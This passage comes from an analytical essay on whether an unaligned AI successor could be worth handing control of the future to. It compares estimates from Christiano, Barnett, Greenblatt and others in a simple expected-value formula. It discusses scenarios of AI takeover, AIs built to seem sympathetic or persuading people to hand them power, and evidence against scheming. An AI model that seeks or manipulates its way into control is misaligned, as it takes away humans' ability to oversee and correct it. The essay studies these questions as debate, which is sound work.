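One reader objected that the comparison was settled by definition, because "misaligned" means bad and humans with well-aimed superintelligence means good. Bensinger replied that he had used "misaligned" for any AI that permanently took control and did something other than exactly what we wanted, whether the difference was small or huge. The objection applies better to the human scenario, which assumes that people have solved every problem of aiming the AI. Its value of 1 is therefore the value of that future if we reach it, regardless of how likely that is. Soares was pessimistic about reaching it, but this doesn't make him more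 willing to accept a misaligned AI, since by his estimates there would be almost nothing to gain.

### The strangers

The pebble and paperclip stories are least useful here, because nobody in them resembles the strangers. Christiano's 2018 essay addresses this case more directly.

Christiano begins by separating two questions that sympathetic people tend to confuse. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary that a person wrote with the help of several language models, describes them as whether an AI is "morally desirable" and whether it is a moral patient, a being whose suffering should concern us. Christiano thinks the long-run future depends mostly on the first. In the comments he applied this to an AI that wants some object to exist, where the object happens to be conscious and have pleasant experiences. He doubted that this would produce much value, because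 nobody would be trying to make the experiences good, and on that view the contented pebble-sorters are also worth less than they seem.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0, then p = 0.9 and f = 0, so u must exceed 0.9. The strangers, valued at 0.8, would fail this test, although they easily passed when the chance of success was one half. His standard partly reflects his judgement of what people would give up by handing over control, and anyone less confident that alignment will succeed would set it lower.

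He was very unsure how good unaligned AIs would be. If forced to guess, he would say that letting them flourish on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, but with more thought the figure could fall to 0% or rise above 90%. His guess implies an average u of about 0.25, which might mean that a quarter of possible AIs are wonderful and the rest worthless, or that all of them are mediocre. If some are good and others bad, being able to tell them apart would be valuable.

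Suppose a quarter of the candidates are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, and a test passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Among those that pass, 75% are good, so u rises from 0.25 to 0.75. For u to reach Christiano's 0.9, the test could pass at most about one in thirty of the bad ones.

For this kind of sorting, he proposes simulating civilisations and testing whether the minds that evolve in them would hand over control to others in their turn. If every civilisation did this, he says, they would in effect be shuffling homes, which seems better for everyone than each running a 10% risk of extinction. He also thinks we can't be sure that we aren't in a simulation ourselves. If we are, and its creators are testing us for kindness, being willing to help a simulated people may be how we get out. This gives even a selfish civilisation some reason to be kind, unless it can fool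 whoever is testing it.

Christiano calls the plan insane and hideously intractable as a way to build AI. If only 10% of civilisations would pass, the builders would need about ten attempts. He suggests saving effort by simulating groups of people as they make the important decisions, and thinks it might be possible to predict what the modern world would do without simulating more than 100,000 people. One commenter noted that a perfect simulation must use less computing power than its makers have, and that the people inside it would need an even smaller simulation. Control could then pass only to smaller and smaller civilisations, unless the makers relied on imperfect predictions. Christiano answered that the makers could show the simulated people mock results and watch how they behaved under many conditions.

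The essay therefore makes it plausible that some unaligned successors would be good. It gives much weaker support for accepting strangers produced by today's training methods, because its argument works best for minds that came about much as we did. Christiano treats an unaligned successor as a backup plan. He would prefer an aligned AI even if a probably good unaligned one were available, because people could then think for longer and hand over later if they still wanted to. If he is right, the future worth 1 already includes the option of handing over to the strangers.

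### The near-copy

Of the three successors, the near-copy most resembles current AI systems and is the hardest to value. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects that even AIs with different preferences will learn from human data and so share most of our social and moral concepts. He is happy to bring them into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as he would with human children whose values differed from his. A successor would have more control than that, and it could share our moral concepts without caring about what they describe. But if his forecast is right, the near-copy's future should look very little like a universe of paperclips.

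How much the near-copy's remaining mistakes matter depends on how its values combine. Suppose a good future requires twenty things, such as freedom, friendship and variety, and the near-copy has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right. If each contributes a twentieth of the value, u averages 0.95. If any one mistake ruins everything, u averages 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. With p = 0.5 and f = 0, people should accept the near-copy in the first case and refuse it in the second, though its values are the same in both.

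Soares's puppet shows illustrate the second calculation, since they keep much of the surface of human life but have no one in them to enjoy it. They don't show that most mistakes would turn out this way. Greenblatt suspects that the range of values close enough to his own is fairly large and that small differences aren't so bad. A participant in the same discussion was less hopeful and concluded that any standard for a good successor breaks easily.

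Greenblatt also points out that an AI that has taken power is not a typical AI. Its developers presumably tried to make it not take power, so its takeover is evidence that they failed to instil at least one important value, and perhaps others. It is therefore risky to estimate u from the behaviour of a polite assistant. This concern applies less to an AI that people deliberately put in charge, although it might have persuaded them to do so.

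Sympathy could mislead people here too. Christiano expects that developers will be able to design AIs to seem sympathetic. A version of his automated PepsiCo might be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it might then look like a moral monster. The paperclip story offers little protection against this, because it prepares listeners for an obviously strange successor.

Greenblatt has given estimates for this comparison, though he said he was incredibly unconfident in them. He guessed that human control would keep about two thirds of the value of a future he controlled himself, and that AI control would keep about a ninth. AI control would therefore be worth about a sixth as much as human control. If failing to keep human control were worth nothing, accepting the AI would make sense only if the chance of keeping control were below one in six. These figures leave out cooperation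 with distant civilisations, which he thinks might account for half of a misaligned AI's value.

### Whether the human future deserves its score

So far the calculation has assumed that people who hold out and succeed will use the universe well. Barnett questions this, and the point matters more to his argument than his charge that people think of paperclips whenever they think of unaligned AI. He says that few humans are utilitarians and that most show little wish to create happy minds for their own sake. They mainly want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families. He expects the number of conscious AIs to depend largely on whether consciousness makes production cheaper, and he thinks this would be much the same with or without alignment. He concludes that alignment work has uncertain and plausibly about zero value for someone who wants as much total well-being as possible.

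In terms of the calculation, Barnett raises u a little and lowers the score of the human future a lot. If that future is worth h instead of 1, accepting the successor is better when

u > ph + (1 − p)f

With p = 0.5, f = 0 and h = 0.3, a successor needs to be worth only 0.15.

Greenblatt disputes h in his reply. He doesn't expect that most future minds will exist to produce goods for someone. He thinks that if humans keep control, more than half of the computing resources beyond our galaxy will probably go towards whatever people with altruistic aims choose after careful reflection. People who never reflect in this way may not want galaxies, he argues. He says the very rich already give a fair share to good causes and spend much of their status money on things like scarce land, which wouldn't use up many stars. He took Barnett to be saying that nearly all the value would come from the minds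 of workers. Barnett at first called this roughly accurate, then withdrew his agreement and said he saw little difference between human and AI consumption from a utilitarian point of view.

Christiano and Barnett also disagree about keeping options open. When a commenter suggested that alignment would let people hand over control later, Barnett answered that this arbitrarily privileges human values. The option is valuable only if the people who hold it would eventually choose well. This is a fair limit on Christiano's argument, but it applies equally to an AI successor, whose later choices might be worse.

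Barnett adds that delaying AI could harm people now alive. They will die of old age within decades unless medicine improves greatly, and advanced AI might bring that improvement. For someone who cares mainly about the present generation, he thinks delay is probably harmful if the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three. He bases this on work by the economist Chad Jones. In Jones's models, a gamble of that size can be worthwhile if people continue to gain a good deal from extra consumption as they get richer. If those gains shrink quickly, only a much smaller risk is worth taking, unless AI also reduces deaths from other causes. Barnett still thinks alignment is clearly valuable for present people, and that a short pause could help them if it made AI much safer, though he doubts it would.

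*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) gives the human future an even lower score. The essay, a pseudonymous blogger's personal guest post for the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. It compares three kinds of future: an optimal world, where the right values guide everything; a compromise world, where reasonable moral views share influence; and an unguided world, where nobody aims at any particular moral goal, much as today. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise world. Human control would probably produce an unguided world, so h would be below 0.01.

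These guesses rest on how much moral theories disagree when resources are vast. Some philosophers think a population's value is its total welfare, while others think an extra life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. The best world by the first theory might contain enormous numbers of barely happy people, and by the second, that world might be worse than nothing. If acting on human values can miss nearly all possible value for this reason, so can acting on the near-copy's. Its u falls along with h, and the argument gives it no advantage unless it reflects better than we would.

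For that reason Bentham's Bulldog says people should look for strong evidence before welcoming AI successors. The evidence should show that the AIs aren't scheming, that they are good at moral philosophy and will change their minds for good reasons, that their preferences are stable, and that they have already handled less important decisions well. The pattern-maker would fail these tests, and the strangers might too. In terms of the calculation, the essay recommends holding out until the AIs pass and then handing over, so its real disagreement with Soares is about who should do the reflecting.

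The essay says that people shouldn't hand over to an AI until they are sure they have solved alignment, unless the alternative is worse. This exception is the weakest part of the plan. By the essay's own figures, an AI with a 2% chance of producing the optimal world and a 98% chance of producing nothing of value would be worth at least twice as much as the unguided world. The only reason not to hand over to it would then be that people could wait for a better-tested AI. The tests of philosophical skill, such as asking professional philosophers for their opinion, would also miss an AI that understood ethics but didn't care about it, so detecting one would depend almost entirely on the evidence about scheming.

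The essay also suggests a less stark choice, in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and reflective AIs decide what to do with the rest. Most people have no plans for distant galaxies and might give them up fairly readily. But the pattern-maker would make poor use of those galaxies even if it kept to the agreement, and people on Earth would have to trust it to do so.
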